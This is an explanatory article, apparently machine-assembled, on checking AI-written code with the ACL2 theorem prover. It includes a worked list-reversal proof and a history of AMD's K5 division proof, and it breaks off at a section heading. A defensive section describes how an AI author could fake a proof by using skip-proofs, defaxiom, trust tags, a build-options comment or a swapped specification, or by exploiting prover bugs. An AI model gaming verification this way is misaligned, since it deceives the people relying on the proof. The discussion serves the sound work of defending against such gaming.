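# Checking AI-Written Code with the ACL2 Theorem Prover: Is Human Specification Work the Limit?

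## What ACL2 is, and the kinds of work a proof about code requires

ACL2 is free software that combines a programming language, a mathematical logic and a theorem prover. Its users write exact descriptions of programs or digital circuits and prove statements about them, and the computer checks every step of the reasoning. The name stands for "A Computational Logic for Applicative Common Lisp". Common Lisp is a long-established programming language, and in its applicative part a function computes a result from its inputs and changes nothing else. The two developers, Kaufmann and Moore, still maintain the system, and their *ACL2 Version 8.7* (2026) presents a release from March. ACL2's best-known users design computer chips. *Industrial Hardware and Software Verification with ACL2* (Hunt, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2016) lists projects at AMD, Intel, Oracle and Rockwell Collins.

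AI language models now write programs, and anyone who wants to rely on such a program needs a way to check that it does what it should. A theorem prover provides an unusually strict check, but the usual objection is the amount of work it takes. The ACL2 entry in the *Conference Report* of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance credits the prover with proofs of deep theorems and adds that it can be labor-intensive. Whether that work still limits the method depends on what it involves.

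### What a proof gives that testing does not

In 2007 Centaur Technology, a small processor company, asked Warren Hunt of the University of Texas to verify the circuit that adds floating-point numbers (the computer's representation of numbers with a fractional part) in one of its chips. *A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation* (Slobodová, Davis and colleagues, 2011) reports that the work found a bug that occurs for exactly one pair of numbers in the chip's 80-bit format. Two 80-bit inputs allow about 10^48 combinations, so no realistic amount of simulation would have found the bug. The finished proof runs in under an hour.

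A proof applies to every input that its theorem covers, even if there are infinitely many, while a test checks only one. For example, ACL2's *Proving Theorems about Models* presents a theorem that a program on a toy machine correctly multiplies any two natural numbers. Real chips accept only finitely many inputs, but so many that engineers use the same mathematical methods on them.

The guarantee's value depends on exactly what the theorem is about. For example, *Design Goals for ACL2* (Kaufmann and Moore, 1994) describes a short C program that computes the square root of a whole number i, rounded down. The program starts with the guess j = i/2, also rounded down, and as long as i/j is less than j, it replaces j with the average of the two. An ordinary compiler turns the program into machine code for a Motorola 68020 processor, and the theorem is about that machine code.

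The *specification* is the formal statement of what the program must do. Here, the result register must end up holding the greatest integer whose square is no larger than i. Kaufmann and Moore also specify that the run produces no error and leaves the processor able to continue afterwards. They limit the theorem to suitable inputs, which matters because the first guess is 0 when i is 0 or 1, and the program then divides by that guess. Somebody has to decide whether to exclude those inputs or repair the program.

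A *formal model* is a mathematical description that the prover reasons about in place of the real thing. Here, the model describes the 68020 chip and covers roughly 80 percent of the instructions available to ordinary programs. If the model differs from the chip, the theorem holds only for the model.

A *lemma* is an intermediate theorem that helps to prove a larger one. For the square-root program, a useful lemma is that the guess j never drops below the right answer when i is at least 2. When the loop stops, j squared is at most i, so j cannot be above the right answer either and must equal it. The lemma is used only in the proof, since people who call the program don't care about the intermediate guesses.

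### From Nqthm to ACL2

According to Moore's *Theorem Proving for Verification*, researchers have understood since Turing that the question of whether a program meets its specification can be turned into whether certain formulas are theorems. The provers of the 1950s and 1960s were too weak for this work, and in 1971, in Edinburgh, Moore and Robert Boyer began to build one for it. *The Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover (NQTHM)* recounts that the prover was at first fully automatic, and that the biggest change came in 1974, when Boyer and Moore programmed it to use rewrite rules, which are equations that the prover applies to simplify formulas. In later versions, the rules came from theorems that the user had already had the system prove, which let the user influence what it did next.

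Nqthm, the prover that grew out of this work, was powerful enough to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Its users also built what they called a verified stack, with a microprocessor design at the bottom, simple application programs at the top, and proofs that each layer ran correctly on the one below. The square-root example comes from the same period. Moore and Heule write in *Industrial Use of ACL2* that a lack of speed held Nqthm back in industry. Its logic was also a programming language, so users could run their models as well as reason about them, but the language was a homemade Lisp and ran too slowly.

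A theorem prover needs to run models quickly because people test a model before they trust it. Kaufmann and Moore describe verification in three steps: build the model, run it on test data to check that it behaves like the thing it describes, and only then prove theorems about it. The model for one layer of the stack, an assembly language called Piton, had 60 pages of definitions. Test runs showed that some of them described a different language from the one its designers intended. A proof would not have exposed that mistake, since a theorem about the wrong language can still be true.

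In 1989 Boyer and Moore replaced their homemade Lisp with the applicative part of Common Lisp, which already had fast compilers, and wrote a new prover, ACL2, around it. Boyer later left the project and Kaufmann became Moore's co-author. Industrial use began in 1993 with a Motorola signal processor. *Efficient execution in an automated reasoning environment* (Greve, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2007) reports that the ACL2 model of that chip ran three times faster on industrial test data than the simulator Motorola had been using, so the model could be useful even to engineers with no interest in theorems.

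### Who does what

ACL2 searches for proofs automatically, but it is also interactive because the user supplies the strategy. Once given a formula, it applies simplification, mathematical induction and other built-in techniques without help until it succeeds, gives up or runs so long that the user stops it. Kaufmann and Moore explain in *Industrial Proofs with ACL2* that some such division is necessary because no algorithm can decide, for every formula in the logic, whether it is a theorem. If ACL2 finds a proof, the formula is a theorem. If it fails, the formula may be false, or it may be true and the prover may need another lemma.

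ACL2's introductory tutorial, *How the theorem prover works*, recommends a routine for proving a theorem. The user submits the theorem, and the prover typically fails and prints the subgoals where it got stuck. The user reads these, thinks of a fact that would help, and submits it as a lemma, repeating the routine to prove it if necessary. ACL2 stores the proved lemma as a rule, and the user tries the original theorem again.

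The routine often works, but on some theorems the prover's approach is wrong and patching cannot fix it. The user must then plan the proof by hand and give it to ACL2 as a sequence of lemmas. The ACL2 documentation page *THE METHOD* warns that no rote procedure will find difficult proofs. The user must supply the insight into why a model has the desired property, which another page, *What is Required of the User?*, calls a "creative burden."

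All of this documentation is written for human users, but nothing in the logic requires the user to be human. A language model can also read a list of stuck subgoals and propose a lemma.

### Five kinds of work

In a verification project, the user models the code, writes the specification, finds lemmas, steers the prover and maintains the proofs. These tasks overlap a little, and real projects seldom record the effort spent on each.

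A program written in ACL2's own language needs little modelling, because its definition goes straight into the logic. For anything else, somebody must first describe the language or the hardware, and that description can be very long. Kaufmann and Moore put their group's model of a small Java virtual machine (the software layer that runs Java programs) and its code checker at almost 700 densely printed pages. But people can reuse a model. Centaur's engineers wrote a translator for Verilog, the language of their circuit designs, and by 2011 it converted some 600,000 lines into a formal model in about twenty minutes. Most of the modelling work is therefore done for the first program in a given language.

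**Writing the specification.** The floating-point proofs at AMD could rely on an IEEE standard that already defined the correct results. Most software has no such document. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, which used a different prover on Java's library code, the only existing descriptions were comments in the source and a text file about the algorithm. These were good enough to understand the code but too incomplete for a proof, so the researchers built the formal specification in stages, revising it after failed attempts. People must also choose how much to specify. Kaufmann and Moore say that the properties proved in industry are typically partial. The AMD theorems covered certain floating-point operations and left many other components of the chips unverified.

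**Finding lemmas.** Lemmas make up most of the written material by count. AMD's K5 division proof of 1995 needed about 1,200, and Greve and colleagues speak of thousands in a project of industrial scale. Counts are a poor guide to difficulty, though. In the proof of one Motorola signal-processing program, a single generalisation took its author many days. In their slides *ACL2*, Kaufmann and Moore list the search for suitable lemmas among the system's drawbacks and call it "often a hard (mathematical) problem". They also argue that much of the high cost of formal methods is a historical accident, because nearly every project formalises again what earlier projects had already done. The remedy is shared libraries. ACL2's files of checked definitions and theorems are called books, and Hunt and colleagues counted 5,780 of them as of April 2016, with about 123,000 theorems.

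**Steering the prover.** A true and relevant lemma can still be useless or harmful, because ACL2 turns it into a rule that changes every later proof attempt. The user chooses among more than a dozen kinds of rule, switches rules on and off, gives hints for particular theorems and interrupts the prover when it loops. This overlaps with the previous kind of work, since stating a lemma is the main way to guide ACL2, but having the mathematical idea is different from getting the tool to use it. Kaufmann and Moore regard the second as a skill of its own, since developing collections of theorems that work well together takes a talent for system design as well as for mathematics.

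**Maintaining proofs.** Changing code can make old lemmas false or irrelevant, so the formal verification team at Centaur re-ran all its proofs every night. Repairing proofs can take little work. When the builders of the verified stack moved it to a new microprocessor, they adapted the assembler, the linker and their proofs in less than one person-week, though the original stack had taken several person-years. The new theorems closely resembled the old ones, which is close to the best case for maintenance. ACL2's shared libraries, called books, change too. *What's New in the Community Books Since the ACL2-2023 Workshop* (Coglio, Jurgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports over 7,000 changes to them in the two years between workshops, although many of these added new material.

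### The question, and a phrase that confuses it

Can ACL2 check code regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it? If so, which of the five kinds of work is scarce, now that language models write both code and proofs?

Older practice partly answers the first part. In the square-root example, an unverified compiler produced the instructions that the theorem is about. Kaufmann and Moore mention a still closer parallel in Ivy, a theorem prover from Argonne National Laboratory. Unverified code generates Ivy's proofs, and a small Lisp program that ACL2 users have proved sound checks each one. The check is the same wherever the proof came from. The obstacles are more likely to be a language with no formal model, or code whose structure makes it hard to reason about. The study of Java's sort found plenty of such code in a handwritten program tuned for performance.

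The second part is harder to discuss clearly because people often attribute all the work of verification to a "specification burden". *KerSpecGen*, a paper on operating-system kernels, for example, calls the difficulty of producing specifications an industry-wide bottleneck, and it counts preconditions, postconditions and invariants as specifications. A precondition is what must hold before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is what the code then guarantees. For a complete program, these do say what the program is for. An invariant is a fact that stays true while the code runs, and it may describe what users want or only help with the proof. Users of a kernel want the invariant that one process can never read another's memory, but only the proof needs the invariant that the guess j never falls below the square root. A team could spend nearly all its time on invariants that only the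 proof needs and still report that specification was its bottleneck.

As a practical test, a statement is part of the specification if someone who relies on the code would need to read it, and a lemma if it is needed only to complete the proof, whatever term the tool uses.

The distinction between lemmas and specifications matters more when a machine does the writing, because ACL2 screens out false lemmas but not faulty specifications. If a language model proposes a hundred lemmas and ninety are false, in normal use the only loss is time, since ACL2 stores a lemma as a rule only after proving it. But if someone specifies the square-root program by requiring only that the square of the result be no larger than i, a program that always returns 0 meets that specification, and ACL2 would prove it correct.

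## How ACL2 checks a program: a worked proof

List reversal is a small enough example to follow through ACL2 from start to finish. Suppose a person writes the simplest definition of reversal and asks a language model for a faster, equivalent program. The person's definition is the specification, and ACL2 must prove that the model's program gives the same result for every list.

ACL2 uses Lisp notation, which puts the function's name inside the parentheses, so `(f x)` means f applied to x. The example needs six built-in functions for lists. `car` returns the first element of a list and `cdr` returns the rest. `cons` puts an element on the front of a list, `list` makes a list out of its arguments, `append` joins two lists, and `endp` tests whether a list is empty. The empty list is `nil`. Kaufmann and Moore, in *A Brief ACL2 Tutorial*, give the usual definition of reversal:

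```lisp
(defun rev (x)
  (if (endp x)
      nil
    (append (rev (cdr x)) (list (car x)))))
```

This reverses everything after the first element and then puts the first element at the end. The faster program comes from an exercise in Moore's *Recursion and Induction* (2008), but a language model could easily have written it:

```lisp
(defun rev1 (x a)
  (if (not (endp x))
      (rev1 (cdr x) (cons (car x) a))
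    a))
```

The extra argument `a` is an accumulator, which holds the part of the answer built so far. A caller starts it at `nil`. On the list (1 2 3) the two functions run like this:

```lisp
(rev '(1 2 3))
= (append (rev '(2 3)) '(1))
= (append (append (rev '(3)) '(2)) '(1))
= (append (append '(3) '(2)) '(1))
= (append '(3 2) '(1))
= (3 2 1)

(rev1 '(1 2 3) nil)
= (rev1 '(2 3) '(1))
= (rev1 '(3) '(2 1))
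= (rev1 nil '(3 2 1))
= (3 2 1)
```

`rev` is slow because each call to `append` copies its first list. Reversing a list of n elements this way copies n(n−1)/2 elements, or 499,500 for a list of a thousand, while `rev1` takes a thousand steps. `rev1` is faster but harder to reason about. *Reasoning with accumulators*, a set of course notes on ACL2s (a version of ACL2 with data types and automatic counterexample search), explains that students were barred from using accumulators earlier in the course because such programs require proving an additional property.

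The two runs give the same result for one list. The claim that the functions agree on all lists is `(equal (rev1 x nil) (rev x))`, where ACL2 lets x stand for any value.

### Termination and measures

Before ACL2 can prove anything else about `rev1`, it must prove that the function terminates. ACL2 requires this proof for every recursive definition because each definition adds an equation to the logic as an axiom, and a bad equation can make the logic inconsistent. Moore's example is a function defined by f(x) = not f(x), which makes f(x) false if it is true and true if it is false. From that contradiction, ACL2 could prove any formula, including the correctness of any program.

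The termination proof uses a *measure*, a quantity that shrinks at each recursive call. For `rev1`, the size of x works. `rev1` calls itself only when x is not empty, so ACL2 must prove that `(cdr x)` is smaller than x in that case. It doesn't matter that the accumulator grows. ACL2 guesses this measure without help, and in the tutorial it accepts `rev` in a hundredth of a second.

Other functions need a less obvious measure. Moore discusses Ackermann's function, which takes two numbers x and y and calls itself twice, one call inside the other. The inner call lowers x and leaves y alone. The outer call lowers y, but its first argument is the result of the inner call, which can be enormous (the function's value at 4 and 3 is already 65,536). Neither argument shrinks in every call, but the pair does if one compares y first and uses x only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their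 first letter and then their second. ACL2 expresses such orderings with *ordinals*, an extension of the natural numbers in which every decreasing sequence still ends. Somebody usually has to supply such a measure, and later experiments test whether language models can.

The termination check rejects programs that can loop forever, so it catches some bad machine-written code before anyone has stated a specification. It can also reject a program that does terminate, if neither ACL2 nor its user finds a measure.

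### Why the first induction fails

The natural way to prove a claim about all lists is by induction, which means proving it for the empty list and then proving that if it holds for the rest of a list, it holds for the whole list. In ACL2, the recursive functions determine which inductions are available. *Induction* (Manolios, 2012) describes how every terminating function gives rise to an induction scheme. The scheme has a base case where the function stops and an induction step for each recursive case, with a hypothesis for each recursive call in that case. The measure used to prove termination also justifies the induction, so ACL2 doesn't need a separate proof that the scheme is valid.

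Applied to the claim about `rev1`, the scheme from `rev` provides this hypothesis:

```lisp
(equal (rev1 (cdr x) nil) (rev (cdr x)))
```

The goal is the same equation with x in place of `(cdr x)`. When ACL2 replaces `(rev1 x nil)` and `(rev x)` by their definitions, the goal becomes:

```lisp
(equal (rev1 (cdr x) (list (car x)))
       (append (rev (cdr x)) (list (car x))))
```

The hypothesis doesn't apply here, because it covers `rev1` only when the accumulator is `nil`, and the accumulator now contains the first element of `x`. For the list `(1 2 3)`, the hypothesis gives the value of `(rev1 '(2 3) nil)`, but the program calls `(rev1 '(2 3) '(1))`.

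A different induction won't help. Every induction hypothesis is the goal with terms substituted for its variables, so the constant `nil` stays `nil` in all of them. ACL2 can't use the induction scheme from `rev1`, in which the accumulator changes, because a function call supplies a scheme only if the arguments that the scheme must change are variables, according to ACL2's *INDUCTION* page.

The claim is true, so the fault lies in how it is stated. The stuck goal is a good clue to a better statement. Both `(cdr x)` and `(list (car x))` occur on each side of it, and the equation doesn't seem to depend on their having those particular forms. If we put plain variables in their place, we get a more general claim:

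```lisp
(equal (rev1 x a) (append (rev x) a))
```

In words, `rev1` returns the reversal of x followed by whatever was in the accumulator. The documentation page on this kind of generalization, *GENERALIZING-KEY-CHECKPOINTS*, describes it as "getting rid of unnecessary specificity". A stronger claim can be easier to prove by induction because the induction hypothesis is stronger too.

### The finished proof

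The general claim has a variable in the accumulator's position, so ACL2 can use the scheme from `rev1`. ACL2's *Induction scheme with accumulators* sets it out for an arbitrary property. One first proves the property for an empty x. For any other x, one may assume that it holds for the rest of the list, with the first element already added to the accumulator. Here, that hypothesis is:

```lisp
(equal (rev1 (cdr x) (cons (car x) a))
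       (append (rev (cdr x)) (cons (car x) a)))
```

The accumulator in this hypothesis is exactly what the program passes to its next call. In the base case, both sides of the equation reduce to a. In the induction step, the left side becomes:

```lisp
(rev1 x a)
= (rev1 (cdr x) (cons (car x) a))           ; definition of rev1
= (append (rev (cdr x)) (cons (car x) a))   ; induction hypothesis
```

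and the right side becomes:

```lisp
(append (rev x) a)
= (append (append (rev (cdr x)) (list (car x))) a)   ; definition of rev
= (append (rev (cdr x)) (append (list (car x)) a))   ; associativity
= (append (rev (cdr x)) (cons (car x) a))            ; definition of append
```

The two sides now match. The step marked "associativity" uses the fact that joining three lists gives the same result whether one starts with the first two or the last two. Proving this fact requires a separate induction on the first list, which ACL2 can do unaided.

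Setting `a` to `nil` turns the general claim back into the original, provided that `(append (rev x) nil)` equals `(rev x)`. In ACL2, appending `nil` to something does not always leave it unchanged. Lisp builds lists out of pairs, and a chain of pairs can end in something other than `nil`, such as the number 3, which `append` would replace with `nil`. The equality therefore holds only for a *true list*, one that ends in `nil`. Moore includes the unrestricted version among the exercises and warns students that some of them may not be theorems. The equality holds here because `rev` always returns a true list. Recent versions of ACL2 deduce this when they accept the definition of `rev`, as newer output from Kaufmann and Moore's tutorial shows.

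After the definitions of `rev` and `rev1`, the complete input is:

```lisp
(defthm append-assoc
  (equal (append (append x y) z)
         (append x (append y z))))

(defthm append-nil
  (implies (true-listp x)
           (equal (append x nil) x)))

(defthm rev1-general
  (equal (rev1 x a) (append (rev x) a)))

(defthm rev1-correct
  (equal (rev1 x nil) (rev x)))
```

Each `defthm` command tells ACL2 to prove a formula and then store it, by default as a rewrite rule. When an expression later matches the left side of the equation, ACL2 replaces it with the corresponding right side. A rule with a condition, such as `append-nil`, applies only where ACL2 can prove the condition. The last theorem needs no induction because `rev1-general` turns `(rev1 x nil)` into `(append (rev x) nil)`, and `append-nil` turns that into `(rev x)`.

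The direction of a rule matters too. `append-assoc` moves nested joins to the right. If a user also stored the reverse equation, ACL2 could loop, regrouping the same expression over and over.

The specification consists of the definition of `rev` and the statement of `rev1-correct`. Anyone who wants to rely on the program has to read both and know what `append` and the other built-in functions do. They can ignore the other three theorems, which are lemmas. `rev1-correct` covers only calls in which the accumulator starts at `nil`.

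The lemma `rev1-general` was the only part of the proof that required a real idea. ACL2 already has a built-in function, `revappend`, that reverses a list with an accumulator, and the library file *rev.lisp* contains the same lemma about it. If a language model called `revappend` instead of writing `rev1`, its user would not have to come up with the lemma.

### Failed proofs and wrong programs

The first attempt above failed on a true claim. Class notes from Northeastern University give an example of an attempt that fails on a false claim, that reversing anything twice gives back the original. In ACL2's logic, `rev` treats the number 7 as an empty list, so reversing 7 twice gives `nil`. The claim becomes true if the input must be a true list. In both cases ACL2 prints some unproved subgoals, and the form of the output doesn't show which claim was false.

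The subgoals can mislead in another way. In Kaufmann and Moore's tutorial, the task is to prove that `rev` agrees with a more convoluted reversal function called `rev3`. They do agree, but ACL2's first attempt fails. The first stuck subgoal contains a double reversal, which is a strong hint about the missing lemma. Without that lemma ACL2 goes on to try other techniques, and one of them replaces the expression `(rev x2)` with a new variable, `l`, which has no connection to `x2`. Part of the resulting goal is:

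```lisp
(equal (append (cdr (rev3 x2)) (list x1))
       (append (rev (rev (cdr l))) (list x1)))
```

This subgoal is false. If `x2` is (1) and `l` is (5 6), the left side has one element and the right side has two. ACL2 reached this false subgoal on its own from a true theorem, so a counterexample to a late subgoal doesn't refute the theorem. For the same reason, users concentrate on the earliest stuck goals, and an agent that feeds ACL2's output back to a language model should probably do the same.

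A counterexample to the theorem itself does settle the matter, and ACL2s looks for one automatically. It can do this because ACL2 functions are also programs. It picks values for the variables, runs both sides of the claim and reports any values for which they differ. Suppose the language model had written this instead:

```lisp
(defun rev1 (x a)
  (if (not (endp x))
      (rev1 (cdr x) (append a (list (car x))))
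    a))
```

This version adds each element to the wrong end of the accumulator, so it returns the list in its original order. It gives the right answer for the empty list, for any list with one element, and for (1 2 1), so it would pass a careless set of tests. But it fails on almost any other list. For x = (1 2), `rev1` returns (1 2) and `rev` returns (2 1). From a counterexample like this, the user knows that no lemma will make the proof succeed and that the program or the specification has to change.

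In ACL2s, a definition can state the data type of the input a function accepts, such as natural numbers, and the search for counterexamples then tries only values of that type. Finding no counterexample is much weaker evidence, since the search could easily miss a bug as rare as the one in Centaur's adder.

### Bringing in code from other languages

`rev1` was already an ACL2 function, but most machine-written code is in other languages. There are three main ways to bring such code into ACL2's logic, and each enlarges the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a completed proof to mean what it appears to mean.

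**Translation into ACL2 functions.** Here a tool reads the source code and writes an equivalent ACL2 definition. For example, this Python loop reverses a list:

```python
a = []
while x:
    a = [x[0]] + a
    x = x[1:]
```

A translator can turn the loop into `rev1`, a recursive function whose arguments are the variables the loop changes. The lemma `rev1-general` corresponds to the loop's invariant, which is that the reversal of what remains in `x`, followed by `a`, always equals the reversal of the original list.

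This route adds the translator to the trusted base, so it must handle every feature of the source language correctly. Integers in ACL2 have no size limit, while a 32-bit unsigned integer in C wraps around to zero past its maximum. If a translator turned C's addition into ACL2's ordinary addition, ACL2 could prove theorems that fail when the real program handles large numbers. Kestrel Institute, a non-profit research group in California that has written many extensions to ACL2, offers this kind of work, which it calls lifting code into logic. It also advertises formal verification of code written by language models.

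The second route is to write a **formal interpreter**, which models the machine that runs the program and leaves the program itself unchanged. Somebody defines a machine state in ACL2, with registers, memory and a program counter. They then define a function that executes one instruction and returns the new state, and another that repeats this step n times. The program is data in the model's memory. A typical theorem has the form "if the memory contains these instructions and the input satisfies these conditions, then after so many steps this register holds the right answer." The square-root proof for the Motorola 68020 worked this way. A recent example is Carl Kwan's *RV32I in ACL2*, in Gamboa and Manolios's *Proceedings of the 19th International Workshop on the ACL2 Theorem Prover* (2025), which models the basic 32-bit instruction set of RISC-V, an open processor design.

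With an interpreter, the proof can be about the exact instructions that the processor will execute, so the user has to trust the model of the processor instead of the compiler. This is attractive for AI-written code because the proof holds regardless of which language the AI used or whether the compiler has bugs. An interpreter also avoids the termination requirement, since running a program for n steps always terminates even if the program itself never does. But the proofs take more work. A single line of source code may become several instructions, and the user has to prove, for example, that writing to one memory address leaves the others unchanged.

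**Generating code from ACL2.** The third route is to write the program in ACL2, prove it correct there, and then have a tool produce C or Java from it. *A Simple Java Code Generator for ACL2* (Coglio 2018) describes ATJ, which turns ACL2 functions into data structures that an interpreter written in Java evaluates. The program can then work alongside ordinary Java code without a Lisp system. The trusted base includes the generator, the interpreter, and the Java compiler and virtual machine. Kestrel also refines specifications step by step into C or Java and uses ACL2 to prove the result correct. A proof about the generated code removes the need to trust the generator, but it requires a formal model of C or Java, which somebody has to get right.

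A third route would be to have the language model write the program in ACL2, which would avoid translating existing code. This would not suit programs that must fit into a large C++ or Python codebase, or those that need maximum speed.

### ACL2's own trusted base

All three routes also depend on ACL2 itself being correct. Many other theorem provers, including Isabelle and Lean, have a small kernel that checks every inference, so a bug in the much larger program that searches for proofs cannot produce a false theorem. ACL2 has no such kernel, so its simplifier, induction code and arithmetic procedures all have to be right. It also runs compiled functions during proofs, so the Lisp compiler has to be right too. In ACL2's *Developers guide*, the maintainers call the source code "large and complex" and admit that they have forgotten how parts of it work.

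Bugs in the prover have been a modest risk for honest human users, because a bug matters only if somebody stumbles on it while trying to prove something false. A language model that makes thousands of attempts, or that is trained to get proofs accepted, is more likely to come across such a bug, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Jared Davis's Milawa project showed that a prover of ACL2's general type can have a much smaller trusted base. *Adding a Computation Rule* (Davis, 2006) outlines the plan to start with a simple proof checker, extend it, and prove that each extension is sound. The first checker accepts only the most primitive reasoning steps. An early estimate put its core at about 1,500 lines of Lisp, against about 200,000 for ACL2, so a person can read all of it. The second checker accepts larger steps, and the first checks a proof that anything the second accepts can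 be proved by primitive steps alone. This continues up to an eleventh level, which resembles a simplified ACL2. By 2015 the project also had a proof that Milawa is sound down to the machine code that runs it.

Still, Milawa is a separate prover for an idealised version of ACL2's logic. ACL2 does not output proofs in a form that Milawa could check, so people who use ACL2 today have to trust all of ACL2. Milawa gives more reason to believe that ACL2's methods are sound, but it can't catch a bug in ACL2's own code.

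### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

A more immediate danger is that ACL2 has commands for accepting statements without proof. `skip-proofs` makes ACL2 assume whatever it would otherwise have to prove, and ACL2's *Skip-proofs* page describes the command as "a quick way to introduce unsoundness". It is meant to let users postpone a tedious proof while they work on something else. `defaxiom` adds any formula as an axiom. An author, human or machine, could use either command to "prove" that the wrong version of `rev1` is correct.

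The third such feature is the *trust tag*, which unlocks operations that ACL2 normally forbids. Under a trust tag, a file can run operating-system commands or change the prover's own Lisp code. It can also install an unverified proof tool, as ACL2's *DEFINE TRUSTED CLAUSE PROCESSOR* page explains. ACL2 prints a notice whenever a file activates a tag, and these notices are the only reliable record of which tags were used. ACL2 also has a command that lists the tags used so far, but the *TTAGS-SEEN* page warns that code running under a tag can hide the tag from that command.

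By default, ACL2 guards against all of this when it *certifies* a book, which means checking the file from beginning to end and recording the result. The *Certify-book* page shows that certification normally stops with an error if it finds `skip-proofs`, `defaxiom` or a trust tag. But whoever runs the check can lift these restrictions, sometimes in ways that are easy to overlook. An environment variable can change the default for `skip-proofs`, and a faster certification mode omits one of the consistency checks, at some risk to soundness. ACL2's build tool also reads its options from a comment in a companion file in the book's directory, as *Custom-certify-book-commands* explains. An AI agent that can write to that directory can add the comment that permits skipped proofs.

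ACL2's *Defttag* page, written with human authors in mind, advises anyone who wants assurance in this situation to certify all the supplied books from scratch and check that none of them used a trust tag, or else examine each use. An old certificate from the author is not enough. Some legitimate libraries need trust tags, and for those the checker can permit only particular tags in particular files.

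None of these precautions stops an author from changing the specification. A submitted file could define `rev` identically to the faulty `rev1` and include a valid proof that the two agree. To keep the specification out of the author's control, the person would write `rev` in one file and let the language model write `rev1` and any lemmas in a second. A third file, also written by the person, would load the other two and state `rev1-correct`. If ACL2 certifies all three with explicit, strict settings, the person doesn't have to read the lemmas or know who wrote them.

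## What people had to write for AMD's K5 division proof

People had to write about 1,200 lemmas by hand for the proof that AMD's K5 processor divides correctly, whereas the proof about `rev1` needed three. The K5 proof is a useful case study because the program is short and an existing standard already defined what it should compute, which makes it fairly easy to see what the rest of the work was.

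In November 1994 the press reported that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes gave wrong results, and by January, as Kaufmann and Moore recall in their slides, Intel had written off $475 million because of the division bug. AMD was then working on the K5, its first chip in the Pentium's class, so it had an urgent reason to want a proof of its own division algorithm. *ACL2 Theorems about Commercial Microprocessors* (Brock, Kaufmann and Moore, 1996) explains that the algorithm was proprietary, so outside mathematicians could not review it, and that there was no time for the usual slow scrutiny of a proof. In May 1995 AMD hired Computational Logic, the company in Austin where Kaufmann and Moore worked, to construct a proof and check it with ACL2. They worked with Thomas Lynch, the AMD engineer who had designed the algorithm.

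### How the program divides

The K5 divides by running microcode, a program of small steps stored inside the processor. The microcode builds division out of the hardware's floating-point addition, subtraction, multiplication and rounding.

To divide p by d, the program first approximates 1/d. A table with 128 entries, indexed by the leading eight bits of d, supplies a rough value, which the papers call sd. The program then improves it twice with a formula known as Newton-Raphson iteration, which replaces sd with sd × (2 − sd × d). For d = 1.5 the right answer is 0.6666…, and a starting value of 0.66 improves like this:

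```
0.66   × (2 − 0.66   × 1.5)  =  0.66   × 1.01    =  0.6666
0.6666 × (2 − 0.6666 × 1.5)  =  0.6666 × 1.0001  =  0.66666666
```

Each step doubles the number of correct digits. Suppose sd is too small by a fraction e, so that sd × d = 1 − e. The bracket is then 1 + e, and the new value times d is (1 − e)(1 + e), or 1 − e². An error of one percent becomes a hundredth of a percent after one step and one part in a hundred million after two.

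The K5's real table gives 0.6640625 for d = 1.5, which is off by one part in 256. With exact arithmetic, two steps would reduce that error to one part in 2^32. But the chip rounds after every multiplication, and it replaces the subtraction from 2 with an easier operation whose result is very slightly too low. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1998) proves that the final approximation is still within one part in 2^28 of 1/d for every d, and never larger than 1/d. In the proof's worst case, rounding and the easier operation account for about two thirds of the remaining error.

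An approximation good to 28 bits is not enough for a 64-bit quotient, so the program builds the quotient in four pieces, much as in long division. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1996), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel*, illustrate this in decimal by dividing 430 by 12, with 0.083 as the approximation to 1/12. Each quotient digit is the current remainder times 0.083, rounded to two significant figures:

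```
remainder    × 0.083        quotient digit    next remainder
430          35.69          36                430 − 12 × 36  =  −2
−2           −0.166         −0.17             0.04
0.04         0.00332        0.0034            −0.0008
−0.0008      −0.0000664     −0.000067         0.000004
```

The four digits add up to 35.833333, which is correct to six decimal places. The first digit is too big, so the remainder becomes negative and the next digit corrects the error. In the K5 each "digit" is a floating-point number with 24 bits of precision. The remainders must be exact, or the later digits would correct the wrong error. The K5's multiplier takes only 32 bits from each number, so the program splits d into a high and a low half, multiplies the digit by each half, and subtracts both products.

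The program has to round more than once when it adds up the digits, and rounding twice can give a different answer from rounding once. For example, the binary number 1.0111 (1.4375 in decimal) rounds to 1 when rounded directly to the nearest whole number. Rounding it first to two binary places gives 1.10, or 1.5, which the usual rule for ties then rounds up to 2.

The K5 avoids this with *sticky rounding*, which drops the surplus bits and sets the last kept bit to 1 if any dropped bit was a 1. Sticky rounding turns binary 1.0111 into 1.01 (1.25 in decimal), which then rounds correctly to 1. The program adds the smallest digits first, uses sticky rounding for the first two sums, and rounds the last sum the way the user asked.

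### A short theorem about a 32-line model

The IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic requires the basic operations to behave as if the processor had computed the exact answer and then rounded it. For division, that translates almost directly into ACL2. This is the theorem as it appears in Kaufmann and Moore's slides, with comments added:

```lisp
(implies (and (floating-point-numberp p 15 64)   ; p fits the 80-bit format
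              (floating-point-numberp d 15 64)   ; and so does d
              (not (equal d 0))                  ; the divisor is not zero
              (rounding-modep mode))             ; mode is a valid way to round
         (equal (fdiv p d mode)                  ; what the program returns
                (round (/ p d) mode)))           ; the exact quotient, rounded
```

The numbers 15 and 64 are how many bits the exponent and the significant figures get, and the sign takes one more. The `mode` combines one of six rounding styles with a precision of up to 64 bits. The theorem also covers *denormals*, numbers so small that the chip stores them with reduced precision.

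Someone who relies on the theorem must also read the definitions of the number format and rounding, so these are part of the specification too. They take up a few pages in the 1996 report.

The function `fdiv` is the formal model of the microcode. It consists of 32 assignments, and two of them, for example, carry out the second improvement of the reciprocal. The first multiplies the current approximation, `sd1`, by a 32-bit version of d and rounds the product away from zero to get `sdd1`. The second finishes the step:

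```
sd2 = sd1 × comp(sdd1, 32)   [trunc 17 32]
```

Here `comp` is the easier version of subtracting from 2. The bracket means that the model rounds the result toward zero, to 32 bits, and aborts if the exponent doesn't fit in 17 bits. Other lines include a claim that the result is exact, and the model aborts if it isn't.

Because of these checks, the theorem would be false if any permitted input caused an abort. The proof therefore had to show that every intermediate result fits in the register the designers allocated to it, which Brock and colleagues say particularly interested the design team.

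The team could also run the model on test data. In the 1996 report, the model took about 0.3 seconds to divide 1 by 3 on a workstation of the time.

### Lemmas that a mathematician would leave out

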